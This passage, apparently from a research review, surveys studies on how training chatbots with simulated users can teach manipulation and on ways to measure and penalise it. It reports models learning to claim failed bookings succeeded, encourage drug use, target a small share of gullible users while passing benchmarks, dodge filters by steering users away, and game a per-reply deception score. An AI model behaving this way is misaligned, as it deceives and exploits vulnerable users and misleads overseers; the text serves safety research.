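Tricks that fail on most people can still do harm. A policy that has learned to bluff because its simulated users never check will go on bluffing after release. Many people will notice, but some will trust the chatbot as much as the simulator did. A sycophantic simulator behaves rather like the trusting user in Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spirals, who takes every report at face value. An average success rate with real users could hide serious harm to the trusting minority. This is an inference, since none of these studies looked at which people the learned tricks fooled.

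The evidence for the second danger is less direct. Suh and colleagues showed that behaviour learned from a human-like simulator transfers to people, but they rewarded the quality of replies and measured preference. The persuasion studies show transfer between simulations. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models learned to present evidence either to simulated listeners who all followed Bayes' rule or to a mixture of listeners who reasoned in different ways. The models trained on the mixture changed beliefs more in new cases. They appeared to have learned to stress causal links, anticipate counterarguments and use weak evidence more carefully. These are mostly ordinary methods of persuasion, and good teachers also anticipate objections, but a policy could apply the same skills to a false claim. The persuasion policy in *Implicit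 Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* also transferred to simulated targets that were not used in training.

A more realistic simulator could plausibly make a model better at manipulating real people, though none of the evidence above shows that this has happened. Training works the same way whether or not the goal is good for the user. If realistic reactions help a policy learn to satisfy people, they should also help it learn to sell to them or keep them talking when the reward measures that.

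Some of the tools already exist. *TRACER* (2026) presents a simulator built to match real users' language and decisions in marketing conversations. It came close to human fidelity in Turing tests, in which judges try to tell a person from a machine. Using the simulator, the researchers found that chat models with better responses were not necessarily more persuasive. They plan to explore using it to train chatbots. Phan and colleagues have a method that could make such training more effective. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and writes notes on how the agent could have anticipated that user's needs. This raised the average score from 29.54 to 31.09 on tasks where anticipating needs is welcome. If the reward were sales, the coaching model might instead write notes on which unspoken doubt to soothe.

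Realistic simulated users could also help prevent manipulation by getting annoyed at pressure, regretting a purchase or leaving. This works only for influence that people notice, since accurately simulated users will miss covert influence just as real people would.

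## Measuring and penalising influence over a whole conversation

To penalise influence that users do not notice, a developer first has to measure it. The developer can count manipulative cues, which takes less work because an AI judge can check each reply separately, or measure how the user changes over the conversation.

### Manipulative cues and changes in people

In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, an AI judge checked every reply from the Google model for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. The model used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given a covert goal but not asked to manipulate.

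Participants rated their view of a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and could then sign a petition. Both versions of the model had more effect than a set of one-sided information cards. But the effects of the two versions did not differ significantly, even though one used cues more than three times as often.

The results for individual cues were mixed. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, uncorrected for the number of tests. People may resist appeals to fear and guilt when they notice the pressure, or the model may have used these appeals mainly with people it was failing to persuade.

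The model also used more cues with simulated participants than with people. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the two behave in conversation. A developer who counts cues only in simulation could therefore overestimate how often they appear in real use.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing manipulation detectors could predict belief change. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after 5 to 10 exchanges. Eight of the nine detector scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the change, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

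The researchers then gave four language models the transcript and the person's starting belief, and asked them to predict the final belief. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.38 to 0.46, much better than the detectors' results. But even GPT-4o, the most accurate model, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. The average change was about 16 points, so predicting no change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. An AI judge that estimates belief change from a transcript would therefore be a noisy source of reward.

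Asking people directly is more reliable, and it can show whether a safeguard works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that people who talked to a covertly manipulative model moved an average of 15.3 points towards its goal, compared with 3.3 points when the interface pointed out the manipulation as it happened. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* has people report their belief as a number after every turn, which also shows when the change occurs.

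Shen and colleagues took their ratings immediately after the conversation, so they do not know whether the changes lasted. The size of a change also does not show whether it was good for the person.

### Scoring a shift in stance

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored both the chatbot's tactics and the user's response to them. They tested 13 chat models in 1,000 scenarios, such as a purchase or a career decision. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then talked to a simulated user for four exchanges. An AI judge rated 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10.

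The judge also gave each conversation a *Manipulation Resistance Index*, where 1 means the user kept their independent judgement and 0 means they gave in completely. The judge identified the user's stance in the first turn and followed it to the last. It looked for changes in how the user understood the issue, perceived the risks or made the decision, and did not count hesitation or a softer tone as a shift.

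The index had a correlation of −0.89 with the total strategy score, so users appeared to give in more when models manipulated more. This is very different from the results with people, and the design probably explains much of the difference:

- The same judge gave both scores after reading the same transcript.
- The correlation uses 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, which hides most of the variation between conversations.
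- GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the chatbot targeted its weaknesses. The researchers had therefore written part of the link between manipulation and giving in into the user's role.

Human annotators also rated the strategies in 1,680 conversations. Their scores correlated moderately with the judge's (0.459), but this comparison did not cover the index.

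CogManip is more useful for showing when different kinds of manipulation occur. Models tended to blur concepts and reframe the user's problem early in a conversation, and to encourage dependency or use emotional blackmail later. A judge who saw only one reply would miss that progression.

The index could also score a user as less resistant when they give up a mistaken view for good reasons, because their understanding of the issue has changed. To distinguish learning from being misled, a measure needs information about what is true.

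### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called *belief misalignment* in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. It is how much further a listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation than before it, divided by the number of replies from the speaker.

Suppose that k facts matter to the listener. Let φᵢ be 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, and let bᵢ be the listener's belief about it. The listener's distance from the truth after reply t is

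d_t = |φ₁ − b₁| + |φ₂ − b₂| + … + |φ_k − b_k|

using the beliefs held at that point. After n replies,

belief misalignment = (d_n − d₀) / n

A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth, and a negative score means they ended up closer. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation.

In one of the paper's four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighbourhood. Suppose that the buyer starts with one false belief, that there is no basement. The seller never mentions the basement and uses four replies to suggest that the house is spacious, peaceful and good for outdoor parties. The buyer now has four false beliefs, so

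belief misalignment = (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75

The seller need not have said anything strictly false. In another of the paper's examples, a customer asks about a laptop's touchscreen, and the support agent praises its "responsive" panel. The customer ends up with false beliefs about the laptop's touchscreen, weight and battery life. Judges who rated the agent's replies one at a time found no deception.

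Belief misalignment also doesn't penalise honest teaching, because it compares beliefs with the truth. An older measure, *deceptive regret*, adds up every change in belief, whatever its direction. In one of the paper's conversations, an honest seller corrects a buyer's two false beliefs. Deceptive regret is high, at 2, because the buyer's beliefs change six times over three steps. Belief misalignment is −0.67, because the buyer ends up with no false beliefs.

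To see which measure best matched human judgement, 20 people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 AI-written conversations.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Share of replies judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of replies judged false | 0.609 |
| Average deceptiveness rating of replies | 0.584 |

The two measures of the listener did better than the three measures of the replies. Belief misalignment's lead over deceptive regret is uncertain, because with 60 independent conversations the 95 per cent interval around 0.788 would run from about 0.67 to 0.87. The comparison also does not show that belief misalignment tracks real beliefs, because the listeners were language models and the human raters judged how deceptive the speaker seemed.

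### What the score leaves out

Belief misalignment depends only on the listener's first and last beliefs. One could instead add up the change after each reply, but the intermediate terms cancel:

(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_n − d_(n−1)) = d_n − d₀

This makes the score suitable for detecting accumulation. In the earlier example, twenty undetectable nudges took a user from 50 to 98 per cent confidence in a false belief. No single nudge increased the distance from the truth by more than 0.05, but together they increased it by 0.48.

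However, the score misses any harm that is done and then undone along the way. By the time Allan Brooks had accepted Gemini's verdict, his beliefs about his theory were probably about as accurate as before he started. A score for the whole period would be close to zero, even though he had spent three weeks in a delusion. A developer could catch such cases by also recording the largest or average distance over the conversation.

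Dividing by the number of replies causes a different problem. The score becomes the average harm per reply, so the same total harm scores lower when it is spread over more replies. If the house seller takes eight replies instead of four to create the same three false beliefs, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.375. A 1,000-reply conversation that took a listener from being right about all five facts to being wrong about all of them would score only 0.005.

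When the score serves as a training penalty, a policy could reduce it by adding harmless replies around the misleading ones, because the score is divided by the number of replies. The division also affects good influence, since correcting two false beliefs scores −1 if it takes two replies and −0.5 if it takes four. The policy therefore has an incentive to correct false beliefs in few replies but to spread misleading influence over many.

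Removing the division would solve this. The scores from successive sessions would then add up to the person's total change, if each session starts from the beliefs the person held at the end of the last one. But people also learn from other sources during long conversations, so the score also counts changes in belief that the chatbot did not cause.

### Training with a penalty on misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues used belief misalignment to train a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters to play the house seller. The policy held whole conversations with a simulated buyer and received its reward at the end. The researchers trained on about 9,700 pairs of dialogues and tested on another 2,400. They compared several training methods:

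| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Untuned model from which training started | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned on a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained for task reward alone | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained to reduce misalignment alone | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The last model had 77.6 per cent less misalignment than the ordinary instruction-tuned model, but its task reward was a quarter lower. The paper describes this drop as no significant sacrifice. The penalty may not have caused it, since a model trained for task reward alone, with a different algorithm, also scored only 0.40. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues halved misalignment with almost no loss in task performance.

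Telling a model to be honest did not reliably reduce misalignment, which fell from 0.40 to 0.33 for Gemma 2 but rose from 0.68 to 0.75 for a large Llama model.

The figures in the table are harder to interpret than the raw scores because the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores in the house task generally range from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a conversation that leaves the buyer's beliefs as accurate as before scores about 0.67. Both 0.49 and 0.11 would then mean that the average buyer ended up better informed. Training would still have improved the model, but by making it inform buyers more rather than by stopping it from misleading them.

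The training results come from this one task, with five yes-or-no facts and at most ten replies from the seller. No people talked to the trained seller, and the simulated buyer is trusting and has no reason to suspect deception. A language model estimates what the buyer believes, so the seller could also learn phrases that make those beliefs look accurate to that model, which would be another form of simulator exploitation.

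### Feedback after the consequences

When the truth is hard to list in advance, a developer can wait for the consequences of a conversation and have people judge those. *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (RLHS) has them judge simulated consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a rater who judges a conversation as soon as it ends is judging a forecast of how things will turn out. The chatbot helped form that forecast, so it can earn a better rating by making the rater too optimistic.

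In the main task, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products. Training data is collected in four steps:

1. The customer asks about the products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer cannot.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for example that the television lacks the resolution the customer needed.
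4. The customer, now knowing the outcome, compares two such experiences and picks the better one. These preferences train the chatbot in the usual way.

The simulation in the third step does not use the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot cannot make the simulated outcome look better by exaggerating, though the simulation may still be inaccurate. A large Llama model played both the customer and the outside world. The researchers ran similar experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

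They measured the *true utility* of each decision, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product does not meet the customer's requirement. If the product does meet it, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 scores 0.8.

In simulation, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. In one case, none of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

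Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people:

| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. This is some of the clearest evidence from human participants that immediate ratings can hide harm, and that training on simulated consequences can reduce that harm.

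However, the experiment covered a single purchase, and participants learned the outcome within minutes, so influence could not build up over weeks. The chatbot also had little opportunity to change what participants wanted, because the researchers told them what to look for, such as 8K resolution, and had them choose from a short list of questions with prewritten answers.

The theory behind the method also assumes that the person's preferences are fixed. If a chatbot persuaded a customer that resolution had never mattered to them, the customer might be happy with the wrong television even in hindsight. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, a person's later rating can reward the system for having changed that person, so hindsight helps most when the person can recognise the outcome as bad.

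### Penalising changes in preference

A penalty on changes in a person's preferences has to compare those preferences with the ones they might otherwise have had. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed such a penalty for systems that choose content for users. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and an item of content as another list, x. The value of the item to the user is u·x, which is high when the two lists match. A system can raise this value by finding better items or by changing the user's preferences.

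The method has three steps. The developer first trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how preferences respond to content. This model then predicts how preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone uses it. Finally, the developer compares the predicted preferences with a baseline of changes considered safe. The distance from the baseline is

D = sum over steps of (uₜ·xₜ − u_safe,ₜ·xₜ)

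where uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender and u_safe,ₜ is what they would be under the baseline. D is large when the content suits the person the system has produced much better than the person they would otherwise have been.

The paper uses two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, under which any change counts as suspect. The second is the preferences the user would develop if the recommender picked content at random, which the researchers call *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, the second baseline would describe someone who could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can collect data on such a person, but random recommendations at least remove the system's control.

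In training, the recommender earns reward for the value of its content according to the user's current preferences, plus the value of the same content according to each baseline. The researchers gave the three parts equal weight. For recommenders trained with a long horizon, the simulated results were:

| Preferences used to value the content | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
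| The user's preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, D relative to the random baseline is 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58. With the penalty, it is 5.28 − 4.57 = 0.71. The penalty also reduced the value that users got, judged by their preferences at the time, by about 30 per cent. A recommender that looked only one step ahead and had no penalty also shifted preferences, but less strongly.

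These figures assume that the developer knows exactly how users change. When the researchers used the learned model instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but it overestimated the value of the unpenalised recommender's content. Measured by the users' initial preferences, the estimate was 1.28 and the correct figure was −0.08. The users were all simulated, and the researchers designed the environment so that recommenders would be rewarded for shifting preferences.

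The random baseline does not carry over easily to a chatbot, because a chatbot cannot hold a conversation by giving random replies. A developer could instead use a deliberately neutral chatbot as the baseline, or predict how the person would have developed without a chatbot. Each choice gives a different penalty. If the baseline is the person without a chatbot, almost everything a good tutor does to a student's interests counts as a deviation. Carroll and colleagues accept this kind of drawback, because their method flags any change not on a list of safe ones.

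### What each method needs to know

Each method replaces the missing information in single-response comparisons with something else that the developer has to supply:

| Method | What it requires | Problem with preferences | Problem with dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | The truth about each relevant fact | Most preferences are neither true nor false | A dependent user may have no false beliefs |
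| Hindsight feedback | A forecast of the consequences | The rater may judge by preferences the chatbot has changed | The user may be content, or the harm may come after the simulation ends |
| Penalty on preference shifts | A picture of the person without the AI | It also penalises welcome changes | Relying on a chatbot can grow without any change in tastes |

Belief misalignment is the most direct of the three when the facts are known, as they are for vaccines or a product's features. It is hard to apply to a conversation about whether to leave a partner. It could have helped with Brooks's mathematics only if the developer had a judge who knew the theory was wrong. If the model that wrote the replies had also judged the theory, it might have repeated its mistake.

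Preferences have no such standard. A developer could combine the other two methods by penalising a change in preference only if it departs from the baseline and the person regrets it. This would avoid penalising the tutor, but it would miss the manipulation of Alice, who was persuaded to be content with her fast food and so doesn't regret the change.

None of these studies trained a model to avoid creating dependence. The third method seems the easiest to adapt, because a developer could compare how much people rely on a chatbot with how much they would have relied on it, or on other people, in a baseline condition. Randomised trials can estimate that difference for a group. For example, the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot and a group with no chatbot.

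But a trial gives one average result per chatbot after several weeks, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each of thousands of conversations. Trial results are therefore better suited to deciding whether to release a model than to training it. To use them in training, a developer would have to build a simulator that predicts growing reliance and check its predictions against the trials.

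## Simulating vulnerable users and users who change

A simulator that predicts growing reliance has to represent people who change, as well as *vulnerable users*, whose condition or traits make harmful influence more likely to work. Training with simulated vulnerable users may teach the policy to exploit them if it is rewarded when they approve of a reply, or to protect them if it is rewarded for how they are doing later. So far there is much more evidence that policies learn to exploit these users than that they learn to protect them.

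### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The current model replies to simulated users, and another language model decides how those users would rate the replies.
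2. The researchers keep the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.
3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. Unlike the usual methods, it does not need pairs of replies to the same history.

They did this in four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users say they badly want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and give high ratings to encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
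- **Booking.** The model tries to book a trip, but the booking tool fails, which the user cannot see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling.
- **Advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it have a good experience and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
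- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users, even when their views were extreme.

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some on advice, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed harmful behaviour. These 2024 models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the results do not show how often a current model would learn the same behaviour.

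### Singling out 2 per cent of users

Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into *gameable* users, who approved of harmful encouragement, and others who preferred sound advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

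Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. This also happened when the backgrounds did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

An example with made-up numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose gameable users approve of encouragement 90 per cent of the time and of honest advice 40 per cent of the time. For other users, the figures are 10 and 80 per cent.

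| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 10 = 11.6% |
| Is honest with everyone | 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 80 = 79.2% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 80 = 80.2% |

A policy that could not tell users apart would get the most approval by being honest with everyone. One that can tell them apart can add another percentage point to average approval by targeting gameable users with encouragement. A developer who watched only the average would hardly notice the change. But in conversations with gameable users, encouragement earns 50 percentage points more approval than honesty, so the training signal for targeting them is strong.

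Paid raters are harder to target individually than users are. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and Williams and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with memory could tailor harmful behaviour to one person's profile.

Standard tests did not detect the targeting. A model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The benchmark questions probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

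### When safeguards backfire

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this data made up 75 per cent of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained.

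Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. They call this *motivated reasoning* and caution that such notes may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

These experiments show that a model can target vulnerable users, but not that its manipulation builds up over time. Each conversation contained only one or two replies from the model, and in most of them the model exploited a weakness the user already had. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour than it did with short horizons.

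All the users were simulated, and their ratings are not typical of real users' ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter if a small minority of people would give such ratings. The earlier evidence that people often rate sycophantic replies highly makes this plausible, but does not show that anyone would reward replies this extreme.

### Rewarding how the user is doing later

The alternative is to score the user's later condition separately from their approval. A policy that encouraged a vulnerable user to stop sleeping would then lose reward when the user's health got worse, even if the user was grateful.

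Users can still reward harmful advice when they rate it later. In the advice task, simulated users rated some replies after acting on the model's advice, and they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful actions because they enjoyed those actions. Like the converted Bob in the conspiracy example, they judged the policy after it had influenced them. An independent score would have to measure something the policy cannot improve just by pleasing the user, such as whether the user's beliefs are accurate or whether they are sleeping and seeing friends.

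The best support for this idea comes from two studies. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, training on simulated consequences reduced regret among real people. Abdulhai and colleagues reduced belief misalignment in simulated house buyers. Neither study included vulnerable users or harm that built up over many conversations, so it is still a hypothesis that such training would teach a policy to protect vulnerable users.

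For the training to work, the simulated user's condition must also depend on the policy's responses, but in many simulations of vulnerable users it does not.

### Users who follow a script

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight chat models on 16 conversations written by a clinician. Each has 12 user messages in four phases. The user starts lonely or curious, begins to form a delusion, becomes certain of it and finally proposes to act on it. In half of the conversations, the user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly. In the other half, the user presents them as ordinary requests, so the model has to infer the danger from context.

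GPT-4o-mini graded each reply from 0 (safe) to 2 (worst) for confirming delusions and for enabling harm. It also counted how often the model suggested professional or social support in the last six replies.

| Model | Confirming delusions (0 to 2) | Enabling harm (0 to 2) | Replies suggesting support, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
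| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

In 39.8 per cent of the conversations, the model never suggested support. Models did significantly worse when the user disguised the delusion and the plan.

Scripting the simulated user's messages gives every model the same test, which makes comparisons fair. But the user becomes delusional at the scripted point even if the model challenges every claim, so the test can show how a model treats someone who is getting worse, but not whether the model made them worse.

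A scripted user would also be useless for training a policy on the user's later condition. GRPO, the training method described earlier, gives credit only for beating the group's average. If the user ends up in the same condition in every conversation, a reward based only on that condition never varies, and the policy learns nothing from it.

### Distress on a schedule

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, used a partly scripted simulator. A language model writes the user's messages in response to the chatbot, but its instructions determine how distressed the user is at each point. In the basic schedule, the user spends four turns without distress, four with mild distress, four with moderate distress, and four with moderate distress and thoughts of harming themselves or others.

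The researchers based 30 fictional users on 40 public reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions. They simulated each user in two versions, one with a delusion and one with the same distress but no delusion. They produced 4,200 conversations with six chat models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 per cent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 per cent. One of these, OLMo-3-7B, suggested help in 37.2 per cent of its final-phase replies when the user was only distressed, but in 8.3 per cent when the user was also delusional.

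When asked to assess the distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in 88 to 99 per cent of the final turns with a delusion and in 94 to 100 per cent of those without one, so they had not simply overlooked it.

Aquilina and colleagues suggest that models become less able to intervene as they go along with more of the user's claims. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of unchallenged claims were associated with fewer suggestions of help (correlation −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, the correlation was +0.26. This fits a gradual build-up, but some models may just be worse at both challenging claims and offering help.

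A test in which the simulated user's distress follows a preset schedule can show how a long conversation affects the chatbot, but it can't measure the chatbot's effect on that distress. Changing how quickly the distress grew made no detectable difference to the average results.

The researchers also tested whether instructions could make the weaker models safer. Asking models to assess the user's distress did not make them confirm delusions less often. They did so significantly less often only when they were asked to check for delusions and then write guidance for their own reply. But the models often got this check wrong. OLMo-3-7B missed 80 per cent of the delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 per cent of the messages that expressed distress but no delusions.

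### Users who react to the chatbot

A simulation can reveal influence only if the chatbot's replies can change the simulated user's condition. The researcher can then start the same user with two chatbots and compare the results.

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) simulated vulnerable users from old Reddit posts. They chose 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and matched them with people who posted about subjects such as cooking or engineering. They gave GPT-5-nano five of a person's posts and had it imitate that person in a 34-turn conversation.

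A classifier then gave each message a *DelusionScore*, its estimate of the probability that the text contained delusion-related language. In a further condition, the researchers told the chatbot the user's current score before each reply. The table shows the average change in the score per turn:

| Chatbot | Users from the delusion-related forums | Same group, with the chatbot told the score | Comparison users |
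|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 | −0.012 |

The first two columns are the most informative to compare because they differ only in what the chatbot knew. A fully scripted user would have produced the same result in both. In this simulation, then, the chatbot's replies changed how the user's language developed.

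It is less clear that the user's beliefs changed. The classifier learned to tell posts in some forums from posts in others, so the score can fall just because the chatbot changes the subject. The researchers also gave the chatbot the same score they used to judge the result. They checked the scores against human ratings and found 76 per cent agreement, but the raters also judged only language.

The simulated users have no friends, sleep or work to affect how they develop. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that two language models may reinforce each other in ways that people and chatbots would not. The study also has no neutral conversation partner for comparison, so it does not show how much of the rise the ordinary chatbots caused.

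### A network of thoughts and feelings

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that represents a user's psychology as a network of events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations, with arrows showing which ones cause or reinforce others. For example, anxiety may stop someone from talking about their problems, which leaves them more isolated and makes the anxiety worse.

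One model, the Observer, builds this network from a description of the person. A second model, the Actor, uses the network to play the person. Some links are hidden at first and can emerge during the conversation, for instance as the person comes to trust the other speaker.

To train the Actor, the researchers have it hold several conversations with a simulated therapist. The Observer reads each conversation and tries to reconstruct the network. Training then favours the conversations from which the Observer recovers the original network most accurately. The networks come from 516 published psychotherapy cases, which the researchers expanded into 3,096 user profiles.

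The researchers also used the simulator to test three chat models with 42 simulated users. GPT-4o had the highest risk score, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5. The failures included bad advice about how to act and excessive agreement with harmful reasoning.

SimAI is closer than a script to what a developer would need to train on a user's later condition. Different replies can set off different chains of reactions, and the developer could in principle measure where each chain leads. But the Actor learned its reactions in conversations with a therapist, so it may not react as a person would to a chatbot that flatters them for weeks.

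### Telling the simulator how the conversation ends

Developers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who becomes frustrated. A common method is to label real conversations by how they went, then train a simulator to write the user's messages with the label as an instruction. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this biases the results, because how the original conversations went depended partly on the chatbot in them.

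In their example, a chatbot recommends one of two products. Customers buy the good one 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent of the time. The original chatbot recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

Suppose a developer trains a simulator on these conversations and specifies in advance whether each simulated customer will buy, using the same 50 per cent rate. The developer tests a new chatbot that always recommends the good product. Real customers would buy 80 per cent of the time, but the simulated ones still buy 50 per cent of the time. If the chatbot always recommended the bad product, simulated customers would also buy 50 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for real customers, so the simulation hides both the improvement and the harm.

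A simulator trained on the chat logs of people who reported delusions would have the same problem if its instructions said that the user would become delusional. The original chatbot may have caused much of the delusion, but the simulated user would still tend to become delusional when talking to a better chatbot. A label such as "easily deluded" causes the same problem if someone assigned it after reading the whole conversation.

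Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend giving the simulator only traits that were fixed before the conversation, along with a mental state that it updates at every turn. Let h be the conversation so far, c the user's fixed traits, z_t their state at turn t and x_t their next message. The simulator first draws the new state and then the message:

z_t from P(z_t | h, z_(t−1), c)

x_t from P(x_t | h, z_t)

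For a vulnerable user, c might describe how strongly praise increases their confidence, and z_t how confident they are now. A flattering chatbot could then make the user worse, and an honest one could make them better, without either outcome being programmed into the simulator in advance.

People in real WildChat conversations wrote an average of 4.31 messages. Simulators that learned from summaries of whole conversations averaged 7.37, apparently because they prolonged the conversation to reach the expected ending. A simulator that avoided this bias by updating the user's state at each turn averaged 4.78. It was still not fully realistic, since 21.1 per cent of its conversations contained highly detailed requests, compared with 11.5 per cent of the real ones.

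In a separate test with shopping assistants, the researchers also told the simulator what instructions the assistant had. With an unfamiliar, very terse assistant, 11.9 per cent of real users' conversations showed negative sentiment, compared with 26.8 per cent for the standard simulator and 12.2 per cent for the simulator with both changes.

### Users who stay too consistent

A simulator can also fail to show influence because it sticks too closely to its character. Tennenholtz and colleagues had an AI judge rate how well users matched descriptions of their mental traits and habits. Real users scored 0.72, even though the descriptions came from their own conversations, while language models instructed to play them scored 0.90. A developer who selects simulators for consistency with their profiles may therefore be selecting against realistic behaviour.

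This is a particular problem when the goal is to detect change in users. If a chatbot persuades a cautious simulated user to take risks, a consistency check may count the change as a simulator error. Training the simulator to pass the check would make the simulated user harder to influence.

SimAI's training may have a similar drawback. It rewards the Actor when the Observer can recover the user's original network from the conversation. The user's mood and openness can change, but if a conversation altered the links between their thoughts and feelings, the recovered network would match the original less well and the Actor's score would fall.

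Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients from SimAI and three other systems. They rated SimAI's patients highest for authenticity, at 4.60 out of 5, but gave them only 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best of the other systems. Li and colleagues suggest that more varied behaviour can look inconsistent even when it is psychologically plausible.

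### What clinicians have checked

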